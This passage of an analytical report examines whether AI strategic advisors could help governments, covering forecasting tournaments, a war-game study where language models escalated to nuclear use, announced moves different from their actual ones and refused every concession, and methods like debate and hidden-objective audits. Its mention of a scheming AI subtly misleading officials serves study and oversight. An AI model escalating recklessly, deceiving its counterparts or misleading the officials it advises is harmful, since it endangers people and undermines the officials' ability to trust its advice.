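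Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup that is open to people and AI systems. An AI system won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AI systems came second and fifth. In the spring Cup, humans took the first two places and an AI system came third.

One Cup is weak evidence about who forecasts better, because it has few questions and hundreds of entrants. The spring Cup had about fifty questions, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares Cup results to exhibition matches. The next Cup runs until 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus.

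Speed may matter more to a government than a small difference in accuracy. The Preseen forecaster estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A ministry could use such a system to update hundreds of forecasts every morning, which no team of superforecasters could do. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, another forecasting company, has already worked for the British government.

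### The questions that governments ask

AI systems that score well on ordinary questions may not do as well on the conditional forecasts a government needs to choose between options. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found the AI systems of the time significantly worse at them. Experts at the institute expected steady improvement but thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters.

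Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Governments tend to call up reserves when they already have reason to fear an attack, so call-ups and attacks are correlated in the records whether or not call-ups help. The numbers below are invented.

| | Government called up reserves | Government waited |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous build-ups | 9 attacks in 30 (30%) | 4 attacks in 10 (40%) |
| Harmless-looking build-ups | 0 attacks in 10 (0%) | 1 attack in 50 (2%) |
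| All build-ups | 9 attacks in 40 (22.5%) | 5 attacks in 60 (8.3%) |

Calling up the reserves lowers the risk of attack in both kinds of build-up. But a forecaster who learned only from the bottom row would say an attack is almost three times as likely after a call-up. That forecast would be well calibrated, yet a leader who took it as advice would make the wrong choice. To avoid this, the forecaster has to account for whatever the government knew when it decided. AI systems could help because they can split a question into far more cases than people can. At least one company tries this, according to Astral Codex Ten, but nobody has studied how well it works.

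Nobody can see what would have happened if a decision had gone the other way, so the institute uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, and play on many times to see the effect. This can show whether AI systems distinguish causes from coincidences. But Freeciv has fixed rules and a complete record of every move, so a system that does well there could still misjudge a real government.

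Astral Codex Ten reports that human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. It lists among their failures a forecast from the summer of 2026, which gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of that year. Forecasters usually start from past cases, which works badly when the pace of progress is changing. These errors are a problem for proposals to use AI advice in deciding how to handle advanced AI.

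*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, April 2025) concluded that no AI system could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints, such as wars and coups, or their consequences. The report, by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute, gave two main reasons. Flashpoints are rare, and the data on past ones are patchy and inconsistent. They also depend on individuals, whose intentions are hard to work out even with good secret intelligence. The report's example is the Tunisian fruit seller who set himself on fire and triggered the Arab Spring.

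The conclusion probably still holds, although no public test since then appears to have checked it directly. AI forecasting in general has improved a great deal, but both reasons remain. Matching superforecasters would not settle the question, because even the best humans do not reliably predict flashpoints.

Flashpoints are hard to warn of reliably simply because they are rare. Suppose that one occurs in 10 of 1,000 country-months (one country watched for one month). A very good system warns of 9 of the 10 and raises a false alarm in only 5% of the other 990, which is about 50 false alarms. Then only 9 of its 59 warnings, or about 15%, are right. Such a system would be useful for deciding where analysts should look, but mobilising in response to its warnings would be dangerous. Balakrishnan and colleagues similarly recommend that models give analysts data points instead of finished conclusions.

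### A simulated nuclear crisis

Researchers have also tested how models choose actions. In 2022, Cicero, an AI system from Meta, reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarises two 2024 studies that put language models into war games. In one, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate. In the other, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

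Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a longer contest so that reputations could form. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a much larger army and a leader who liked risks. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

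In each turn, a model first assesses the situation, its opponent and its own abilities. It then predicts the opponent's next move. Finally, it announces an intended move and chooses its actual move, which can be different. Both sides move at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options that runs from complete surrender through sanctions, conventional war and nuclear threats to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions. Accidents sometimes push a nuclear-level move one to three steps up the ladder, and only the side that made the move knows it was an accident.

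The side with the higher number takes territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points wins the game. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win, but in six of them one side won outright well before then.

The next table shows how often each model reached four levels, as a share of the 14 times it played a side.

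| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or more) | Tactical nuclear use (450 or more) | Strategic nuclear threat (850 or more) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne counted tactical nuclear use, meaning smaller weapons against military targets, in 95% of the games. That figure may be slightly too high. A tactical strike is rated 450 on the escalation scale and a threat to destroy cities is rated 850, so counting everything from 450 up as "use" can include a game in which a leader only made threats.

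All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, after choosing moves just below it.

Threats rarely worked. Among the 268 nuclear-level moves where Payne could see the response, the opponent de-escalated after only 25%, and after 18% of those at 450 or more. Trust did not prevent escalation either. Opponents rated Claude highly credible, but when Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear weapons on turn 4 and ended on turn 7.

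Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them during the tournament, even when losing badly. The mildest option they chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times, or in about 7% of moves. When models de-escalated, they used less violence but did not offer the other side anything.

In simulated crises, GPT-5.2 lost every game against the other models when there was no deadline, mostly because it held back and they detected this. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games. In one game against Gemini, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then on turn 19 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident escalated the strikes to all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less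 than it announced. Claude won all six of its games without deadlines but only two of six with them.

The three models would give a government different advice in the same crisis. The effect of deadlines is more worrying for someone choosing an advisor, because a ministry could find a model cautious in tests on slow, open-ended problems and then use it in an emergency.

### How much the game explains

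Payne addresses the likely criticism that the Cold War setting led the models to act out what they had read about the Cold War. He replies that the models played both sides and kept the same habits on each. They also behaved very differently from one another in the same setting, so the setting did not dictate their choices.

This is a good defence of the differences between models but a weaker one of the overall level of violence. Every model got the same setting, so a push towards violence that affected all of them equally would not show up as a difference between them. The scenarios did push strongly towards violence. In one, players are told that whoever strikes first will probably survive and whoever hesitates faces annihilation. In another, defeat means the end of the regime, and the instructions mention the nuclear taboo only to add that "all options must be considered".

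The scoring in Payne's game also encourages escalation. A side gains territory by choosing the more violent option, and one side's gain is always the other's loss, so no settlement leaves both better off. A model that refused every concession may therefore have understood the game quite well. In real crises, there is often a settlement that benefits both sides. In 1962, the Soviet Union took its missiles out of Cuba, and the United States promised not to invade and secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

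The game's rules do not fully explain the escalation, because they allowed restraint that most pairings did not show. When GPT-5.2 played itself without a deadline, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, although one was slowly losing ground. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that held Kennedy and Khrushchev back. He also considers whether the human taboo against using nuclear weapons may be more fragile than it looks, since no great-power crisis has yet pushed it far enough to break it.

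Two changes would make the result easier to interpret. People could play the same game, which would show how much of the escalation comes from the rules. A second version could reward both sides for a settlement, and refusing to make concessions in that version would be much more alarming. Payne warns that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding and that newer models may behave differently. He says some follow-up work is under way. All three companies have since released newer models.

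### What tests of the model alone leave out

In Payne's games, every opponent was another language model. Each model learned to predict opponents that were trained on many of the same texts and wrote in the same way. A real rival could be a president with generals who may disobey him, an economy that may soon collapse, and a public he has lied to. Claude's forecasts of its opponents were the most accurate in the tournament, but this is weak evidence of how well it would predict a politburo.

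The models also played leaders rather than advising them. Payne's instructions gave each model a personality and made one of the two leaders unpredictable and dramatic. A model that plays that leader well might still give sober advice to the opposing leader. The games don't show whether it would, because nobody asked the models for advice.

Forecasting tournaments also leave out the leader who would use the forecasts. *Tetlock Among the Machines* suggests that producing accurate forecasts may turn out to be easier than working out how to use them. If an advisor forecasts that a call-up would cut the risk of attack from 20% to 12%, a president might ignore both numbers or treat 12% as safe. She might also have asked for the forecast only after making her decision. The advisor's Brier score would be the same in each case because it measures only the accuracy of the forecasts.

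A more informative experiment would put two groups of experienced officials through the same crisis exercise, with other people playing the rival, and give only one group the AI advisor. Researchers could then compare the groups' decisions and count how often officials overruled the advisor when it was right. They would also need cases where the advisor was wrong, to see whether the officials noticed.

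## Whether better judgment would change what states achieve

Better advice may not make a state much more successful, even when officials accept it. Sceptics give several reasons, and a small calculation shows how much each one reduces the value of good advice.

### What perfect advice is worth

A government sees signs of a threat, perhaps a planned attack, and the threat is real with probability 0.3. Acting costs 20 and removes any danger. Ignoring a real threat costs 100. (The numbers are invented.)

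With no further advice, the government should act and pay 20, because ignoring the threat costs 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average. Now give it a staff that is right 80% of the time, both when the threat is real and when it isn't. If the government follows the staff, it pays on average

$$0.3 \times (0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 100) + 0.7 \times (0.2 \times 20) = 10.8 + 2.8 = 13.6$$

With the staff's advice, the government's expected loss is 13.6. Real threats, a fifth of which the staff misses, account for 10.8 of this, and false alarms account for 2.8. With a perfect advisor, the government would act only against real threats, and its expected loss would be 0.3 × 20 = 6. So the staff reduces the expected loss by 6.4, and a better advisor could reduce it by at most another 7.6.

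However, the government may not always follow the advice. If it follows the perfect advisor half the time and its staff the rest of the time, the gain is 3.8. The gain is also 3.8 if it always follows an advisor that is right 90% of the time. In this example, then, winning the leader's full trust adds as much as raising the advisor's accuracy from 90% to 100%.

### Outcomes that nobody can predict

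The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *System Effects* (1997) that states form a system, in which nobody can work out the result by adding up each state's moves. For example, a state that calls up its reserves may reassure an ally and deter a rival, as intended. But it may also alarm a third state into moving its own troops, and the rival may then strike before it is surrounded.

In *Is Strategy an Illusion?*, Betts examines ten reasons to think effective strategy is impossible in war. He replies to each but still concludes that the prospects of carrying out any particular strategy successfully are weak at best. One of the ten is that people judge strategists by results the strategists could not have known in advance. The same doubt would apply to an AI that had advised a state in two successful wars.

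The meteorologist who described the butterfly effect concluded that precise weather forecasts very far ahead are probably impossible. In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Joel Brenner (2026), a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues that politics is even harder to forecast, because governments react to one another's moves. He gives the example of Pearl Harbor. The riskier an attack looks, the less the defender expects it, which makes it less risky for the attacker. Developers can train an AI system to consider this paradox, but the attacker can consider it too.

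Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* similarly accepts that AI could help win battles and elections but doubts that any planner, however clever, could fully predict or control them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the remaining error is due to chance.

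The 2026 tournaments fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction so far, since the best AI systems matched the best human forecasters and did not clearly beat them. But the results would look the same if the systems were still improving and just happened to match human forecasters that year. A large and lasting lead for the systems would show that the prediction was wrong.

If nobody can be right about threats more than 85% of the time, the best possible advisor in the example adds 1.9 instead of 7.6. Nobody knows the real limit, and it probably differs a lot between questions. It may be much lower for predicting the outbreak of a revolution than for predicting a parliamentary vote when all members have declared their positions.

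### Facts that are secret or not yet settled

An advisor can also fail for lack of information. Brenner notes that spying on countries such as North Korea remains difficult and that American secrecy rules limit the use of data the government already has. In 1962, he writes, the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days because officials disagreed about how dangerous the flights were. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before. Brenner thinks a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same mistake.

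The example also counts a little against him. CIA director John McCone suspected missiles at the time because the new Soviet anti-aircraft batteries in Cuba made more sense if they were guarding something important. He may have been lucky, but the evidence did leave room for better judgment. A better advisor might also have told the president how valuable another reconnaissance flight would be.

Other facts do not exist yet. If the rival's president will decide on Friday, after hearing his generals, no call intercepted on Tuesday can reveal his decision. The most accurate forecast might then be 50%, which would not much help a government decide whether to mobilise. But the government can still influence his decision. To do that it needs to know what would sway him, and one advisor could be much better than another at working that out.

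In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2026), Brenner expects AI to improve short-term political forecasts but not to end strategic surprise. He values even a few extra hours or days of warning.

### Plans that reach years ahead

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that greater intelligence helps less as plans reach further into the future. They distinguish work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design or a program, from strategies that nobody can judge with confidence until someone has carried them out. They expect AI's main advantage to be in the first kind.

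Barak and Edelman again base their main argument on weather forecasting. A sophisticated model easily beats a simple one at predicting tomorrow's weather, but its advantage shrinks as the forecast looks further ahead, until neither does better than the seasonal average. They think economic forecasting behaves in much the same way. They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who coined the term "superforecaster". He advises forecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can answer and questions that nobody can answer, and to work on those in between, where effort improves the forecast.

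To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI advisor can remove 90% of the uncertainty about next week and the best staff can remove 60%, and that both figures halve for every six months further ahead they forecast. Two years ahead, the advisor removes about 5.6% and the staff about 3.8%. The advisor still removes 1.5 times as much uncertainty as the staff, but the gap has shrunk from 30 percentage points to less than 2, and a leader would hardly notice it.

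Barak and Edelman also cite the results of Swedish army entrance tests. Men who became doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, and economists about 1. Heads of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6, although all of these leaders earned more than the doctors. Barak and Edelman infer from this that societies do not choose the cleverest people as leaders. That is fair, but the scores are weak evidence about advisors, because a mayor needs to win elections and can hire an economist who is cleverer than he is.

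They are much more sceptical of an "AI CEO" than of an "AI advisor". The AI CEO would follow a long plan that nobody could explain briefly, like a chess program that gives up its queen because of thousands of lines of play, so people would have to trust it blindly. They see little or no evidence that such plans would work outside games. The AI advisor would simulate the effects of decisions and explain its suggestions in terms of something measurable, such as market share. They consider this kind of help with high-level strategy plausible, though less well supported than AI engineering.

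One part of the essay is out of date. In 2022, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) had little success outside games, but developers have since used it to make models much better at programming and mathematics. However, these tasks have quick, checkable results, so this progress doesn't contradict the essay's distinction.

The argument is weaker against advice that a government can revise. A state can follow a rough direction for ten years while planning its specific moves only a month ahead, a range over which even Barak and Edelman expect AI to do well. Long-range judgment matters most for choices that a government cannot undo, such as giving up nuclear weapons or signing away a province.

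### Goals, power and closed minds

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin raised another objection with Carl Shulman, that politics is about power and not only about understanding the issues. Ministers can agree on every forecast and still disagree about calling up reserves, because the call-up would ruin the harvest in one minister's region and please the voters in another's. Better forecasts may even worsen the disagreement by showing each minister exactly what he stands to lose.

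Opponents may also want the government to fail, as in the vaccine sabotage Wiblin asked about. Shulman mentioned the accusation that congressional Republicans blocked measures under President Obama and then campaigned against the deadlock.

Leaders may also refuse to listen. In 1973, Israel's head of military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not risk crossing the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it meant to. As a more recent example, Brenner says President Trump was certain that Iran's government would collapse before it could close the Strait of Hormuz.

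In 1941, senior American officers refused to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought the scenario too improbable. AI might have helped, since software can run a thousand improbable scenarios overnight without taking up officers' time. But the officers would still have had to take the result seriously, which seems unlikely when they had already dismissed the scenario.

### Orders that nobody carries out properly

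A leader can get the right advice, take it and still fail because ministries carry out her orders late, partly, or in their own way. In the example, suppose that acting on a real threat prevents only half the damage, so that the total cost is 70, with 20 for acting and 50 for the remaining damage. The government's expected cost is then 25.6 with the staff and 21 with a perfect advisor, so the most that better advice can save falls from 7.6 to 4.6.

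The next table combines the objections.

| Situation | Most that a better advisor can add to the staff |
|---|---|
| Perfect advice, always followed, and action works fully | 7.6 |
| Action prevents only half the damage | 4.6 |
| The government follows the advisor half the time | 3.8 |
| Nobody can be right more than 85% of the time | 1.9 |
| All of these limits together | 0.6 |

Each limit alone leaves some of the gain, but together they remove more than nine tenths of it. This is the best reason to doubt that a brilliant advisor would transform a badly run state. The advice could still be valuable, though. If ignoring a real threat costs $1 trillion, 0.6 on this scale is worth almost $6 billion for a single decision.

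The table also limits the government to two options. Suppose the advisor thinks of a quiet measure that costs 5 and works as well as the old one. Using it every time would cost the government 5, compared with 6 for perfect foresight with only the old options. An advisor could therefore be worth more for its ideas than for its forecasts, although somebody would still have to predict correctly that the new measure would work.

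### Prediction and judgment

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) argues that as machine learning makes prediction easier, the good data and clear judgment needed alongside it become more valuable, much as cheaper printers increase demand for paper. Both may be scarce in war. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that armies that rely more on AI will depend more on people, and they expect plenty of uncertainty, friction within organisations, and controversy.

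Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, summarises their account of a decision as data, prediction, judgment and action. Judgment here means working out which action best fits one's goals and values. In the example above, judgment sets the 100 for the damage and the 20 for acting. A minister who accepts those values should act if the threat has more than a 20% chance of being real, while one who puts the damage at 50 should act only above 40%. If both think the chance is 30%, they will disagree about whether to act, and a second opinion on the probability will not settle the matter unless it moves their estimate below 20% or above 40%.

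With a perfect forecast, the two ministers in the example would agree, because both would act if the threat was real and wait if it was not. Better prediction of a single threat can therefore make judgment less important. Goldfarb and Lindsay's conclusion requires a further condition, such as that a government uses easily produced forecasts to make many more decisions, or that forecasts remain uncertain. Both conditions seem likely in war.

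Goldfarb and Lindsay were writing about statistical prediction, but a superhuman strategic advisor would do more than predict. It could tell a minister that she is overrating the damage from an attack, or that a military call-up would undermine a treaty she cares about more. People would then lose much of their advantage in judgment. They would still have the right to decide what the state's goals should be, because that right does not depend on making the decision better than a machine would.

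*Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) opens with a warning from the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz that no model can support a commander at all times. Clausewitz wrote that a commander who has to fall back on talent will find himself outside the model. His warning is a better argument against a fixed set of rules than against a system that can reason about a new situation, but nobody has tested such a system in a war that differs much from earlier ones.

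### Shulman's replies

Wiblin suggested that some listeners would see Shulman's hopes as typical of people who think the social world is as easy to fix as physics. Shulman responded by repeating his point that some people already answer political questions better than others.

The record of the superforecasters suggests that political outcomes are not pure chance, and there is some evidence about governing too. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), studied countries whose leaders had died in office of natural causes or in accidents. They found that economic growth changed after these deaths by more than chance would explain, mainly in autocracies. So it can matter who governs, at least where few institutions constrain the leader. The study doesn't show whether the difference came from the leaders' judgment or from something else, such as greed.

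Differences between people also don't show that much improvement is possible beyond the best of them. As evidence of room to improve, Shulman pointed out that people understand disease and the economy better than they did 200 years ago, and he expects AI to increase the effort that goes into such questions by many orders of magnitude. That is a good reason to expect better theories, for example about which sanctions work. But it doesn't help with a secret nobody has obtained or a decision nobody has made, and Shulman expects very good forecasting only "within the limits of what is possible". It also does little to answer Barak and Edelman's argument about long plans, because more effort brings little gain on questions about a future too distant for anyone to predict.

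In Shulman's COVID-19 example, governments lost a great deal by neglecting good advice that already existed. This counters the worry that states have little left to gain from better judgment, but it strengthens the worry that closed-minded officials could neglect a better advisor too.

His answer is that the advisor only has to convince people who already hold power. The leaders of China or the United States could use systems that their own allies had built or checked. They would have a reason to listen, because leaders who get bad results may lose office. This seems right about leaders who recognize the limits of their knowledge, but less convincing about those who don't. In 1973, Israel's intelligence chief had every reason to want the truth, but that did not make him doubt his own judgment.

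On power, Shulman relied on voters with honest advisors, as he did against sabotage. He thought that voters asking even a simple question, such as whether they are better off than four years ago, would push politicians towards good results. This addresses rivalry inside a democracy if enough voters use such advice, but not rivalry between states, because they have no common electorate to hold both sides to account.

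Officials seem to expect AI to matter here. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with senior national security leaders, lists states' ability to understand and adapt to their strategic environment among three areas in which AI will change the balance of power. The team's employer, OpenAI, sells AI to governments, and this is evidence of expectations rather than results. Still, people who have worked with current government systems may know how much those systems could improve.

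Shulman's most useful reply concerns execution. If AI supplies the trusted experts that a president cannot hire, a leader could have one read every contract and track every delayed shipment. This would address the part of the execution problem that comes from a lack of skill and attention. It would help much less with officials who understand an order and oppose it, or with courts and legislatures that can block it. A system that follows up orders in every ministry would also be running part of the government, and a leader would need much stronger grounds for trusting it to do that than for reading its advice.

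## How a leader could come to trust advice that cannot be checked

A leader who cannot tell whether a recommendation is right may have good reasons to trust the advisor that made it, just as a patient can have good reasons to trust a surgeon. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks where such reasons could come from when two experts disagree and a novice knows too little about the subject to tell who is right. A president is in the novice's position when her general staff tells her to wait and an AI advisor tells her to call up the reserves.

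Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had called a layperson's trust in an expert blind, because she does not have the expert's reasons for his conclusion. Goldman replied that she can have other reasons to trust him. For example, a juror who did not see the crime can find out whether each eyewitness was there and how good his eyesight is. Goldman listed five similar checks on experts, and each has an equivalent for an AI advisor.

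| Goldman's evidence | Equivalent for an AI advisor |
|---|---|
| The experts' track records | Scored forecasts on questions that now have answers |
| Agreement from other experts | Several models that give the same advice |
| The arguments on each side | A debate between models in front of the leader or her staff |
| Appraisals by people who know the field | Audits by laboratories and outside evaluators |
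| The experts' interests and biases | Tests for hidden objectives |

### Track records

Goldman thought that track records might be the novice's best evidence of which experts to trust, because a novice who cannot judge an answer when it is given can sometimes judge it later. His example was an eclipse. In 2000, only a specialist could work out whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. A leader can check an AI's forecasts about a rival's army in the same way, by waiting to see whether they come true.

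The difficulty is the number of forecasts it takes to separate skill from luck. Suppose two advisors answer the same questions, and for each question the president's staff subtract one Brier score from the other. The difference averages 0.02 and varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.15. Over *n* questions, the uncertainty in the average is 0.15/√*n*. To rule out chance at the usual 95% level, the average has to be at least 1.96 times that uncertainty, so

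$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.15}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 216$$

A gap of 0.02 matters because, in the example of the hundred troop build-ups, it is roughly the difference between the forecaster who gave every build-up a 10% chance of attack and the one who picked out the dangerous ones.

Even 216 is optimistic, because if the true gap is 0.02, the measured gap will fall short of the threshold about half the time by chance. A government that wants an 80% chance of detecting the better advisor needs about 440 questions. If the gap is only 0.01, the simple calculation that gave 216 already gives about 860.

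Wars and crises are far too rare for this. A government that faced five serious crises a year and scored one forecast in each would need 43 years to collect 216 results. It could ask many questions about each crisis, but the answers would be correlated, because an advisor that misreads the rival's president will get most of them wrong. If the staff asked 18 questions about each of 12 crises, and the score differences within a crisis had a correlation of 0.5, the 216 questions would be equivalent to 216/(1 + 17 × 0.5), or about 23, independent ones.

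Large gaps show up much sooner. With the same standard deviation, a difference of 0.10 is clear after about nine questions. A government can therefore identify a bad advisor from a modest record, but it needs a very long one to tell whether a good advisor beats an excellent staff, which it needs to know before calling the advisor superhuman.

A track record is also evidence about one version of a model, and suppliers replace their models often. Goldman accepted that trust in proven experts can extend to the people they train. That inference is weaker for software, because a new version may be better at most things and worse at judging one particular government. Finnveden notes that the organisation behind an AI can build a record too, and that record can carry over when the model is updated.

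### Agreement between models

A president who does not trust one model could ask five, but if all five recommend calling up the reserves, their agreement may be no stronger evidence than one recommendation. Goldman illustrates this with a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. However reliable the guru is, a hundred followers who agree with him add no evidence.

What counts is whether the second expert would be more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. For two models A and B that both warn of an attack, the value of B's warning is the ratio

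$$\frac{P(\text{B warns} \mid \text{A warns, an attack is coming})}{P(\text{B warns} \mid \text{A warns, no attack is coming})}$$

A ratio of 1 means that B's warning adds nothing. Suppose the president initially puts the chance of an attack at 20%. Model A warns before 80% of real attacks and in 20% of harmless cases, so its warning multiplies the odds by four and raises her estimate to 50%. The effect of B's warning depends on how B is related to A.

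| Model B | Ratio | President's estimate after both warn |
|---|---|---|
| As good as A, with independent errors | 4 | 80% |
| Warns with A 95% of the time when A is right and 75% when A is wrong | 1.27 | 56% |
| Always agrees with A | 1 | 50% |

Recent measurements suggest that language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. In a comparison of 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, but so did accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. A government that buys the best model from each of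 three companies may therefore get less independent advice than it expects.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since people also fall for tempting wrong answers. But it matters little to the president why her advisors make the same mistake.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked at forecasts, which are closer to strategic advice. He put 568 resolved questions from the Metaculus platform to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each pair of models he compared the errors, meaning the forecast probability minus the outcome, and found an average correlation of 0.77. By the standard formula for averaging forecasts, three models with that correlation are worth about

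$$\frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.77} \approx 1.2$$

independent ones. (Spiro gives 1.3.)

The figure of 0.77 probably overstates the problem. Every model's error on a question depends on the same outcome, so two forecasters who stayed near 50% on everything would have highly correlated errors even if they shared no misconceptions. The models were also old by 2026, had no search tools, and had Brier scores between 0.161 and 0.183, about twice as bad as the Metaculus community's 0.084. Some may have known the answers from their training, but leaving out the 154 questions where this seemed most likely raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.78.

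Spiro also found hints that the models had learned their biases from people. Before ChatGPT came out, human forecasters on Metaculus overestimated the chance of events in much the same subjects as the models do. On technology questions, humans and models both overestimated by an average of 25 percentage points. The comparison covers only five subject categories, so the similarity could be chance. If the models did learn their biases from people, agreement between a president's AI advisor and her human staff is weaker evidence that they are right, since both may have absorbed the same mistaken assumption from the same newspapers.

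A majority vote among AI models does not correct errors that most of them share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Part of the vote's poor result may come from giving weak models the same vote as strong ones. But a leader faces the same difficulty, because the right answer is nearly always among the 15 and the vote does not show her which one it is.

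A better approach is to choose advisors that make different errors. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) combined several models' forecasts on questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but it was the hardest to replace in the best combination because its forecasts differed most from the others. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model. Giving each model a different part of the evidence also kept them from copying one another.

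A ministry could send the satellite images to one model and the intercepted calls to another, and record each model's forecast before it sees the other's. Each forecast would be somewhat less accurate because neither model sees everything, but agreement between them would be stronger evidence that they are right. Capable models agree so readily that disagreement is a useful warning. If two strong models read the same reports and one puts the chance of an attack at 10% while the other puts it at 45%, the staff know to read those reports themselves.

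### Debate before a weaker judge

The novice can also learn from hearing the experts argue, and Goldman distinguishes two ways this can happen. Sometimes the novice understands the argument well enough to accept the conclusion on its merits. More often she does not, but she can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other does not, and infer that the first probably knows more.

Goldman distinguished this from eloquence. Quick, smooth answers are a poor sign of knowledge, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. They are almost no sign of knowledge in language models, which write fluently whether they are right or wrong.

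In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed using debate to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Two copies of a system defend opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides who has won. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. If one copy claims in a long argument that a rival state's trains cannot carry tanks, the other can point to that claim and produce a photograph of a tank on a train. The judge then has to check only the photograph rather than the whole argument.

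Irving and his colleagues supported the idea with a mathematical analogy and a small experiment. The judge, a program, had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% when two debaters took turns choosing them.

In a later experiment in 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges had not read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and that of weaker models acting as judges from 48% to 76%. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks. Debate again helped when the debaters had read something the judge had not. When the judge had the same information as the debaters but was less capable, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone.

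A president can check some parts of a strategic argument against a quoted source. For example, an advisor that has read 10,000 reports can quote the one that shows the field hospitals are empty. But she can't learn from a quotation whether the rival's generals would see a call-up as a threat. The experiments give more reason to expect debate to help with the question about the hospitals than with the one about the generals.

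Shared errors weaken debate as well. If both debaters wrongly conclude that a missile cannot reach the capital, neither will challenge that claim before the judge. An AI judge may make the same error. Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers and found that the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have made the same mistake.

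In 2024, Finnveden proposed experiments to find out which kinds of exchange between people and AI lead people to the truth. Researchers would use questions whose answers become known within a year. Some studies would try to produce the best possible forecasts. In others, a hostile team would make the AI as subtly misleading as it could, and researchers would see whether people advised by it noticed or ended up believing terrible forecasts. If people were fooled, he argues, a government should assume that a scheming AI could fool it too. The proposal would suit defence ministries well, since they already run exercises with hostile teams.

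### Audits for hidden objectives

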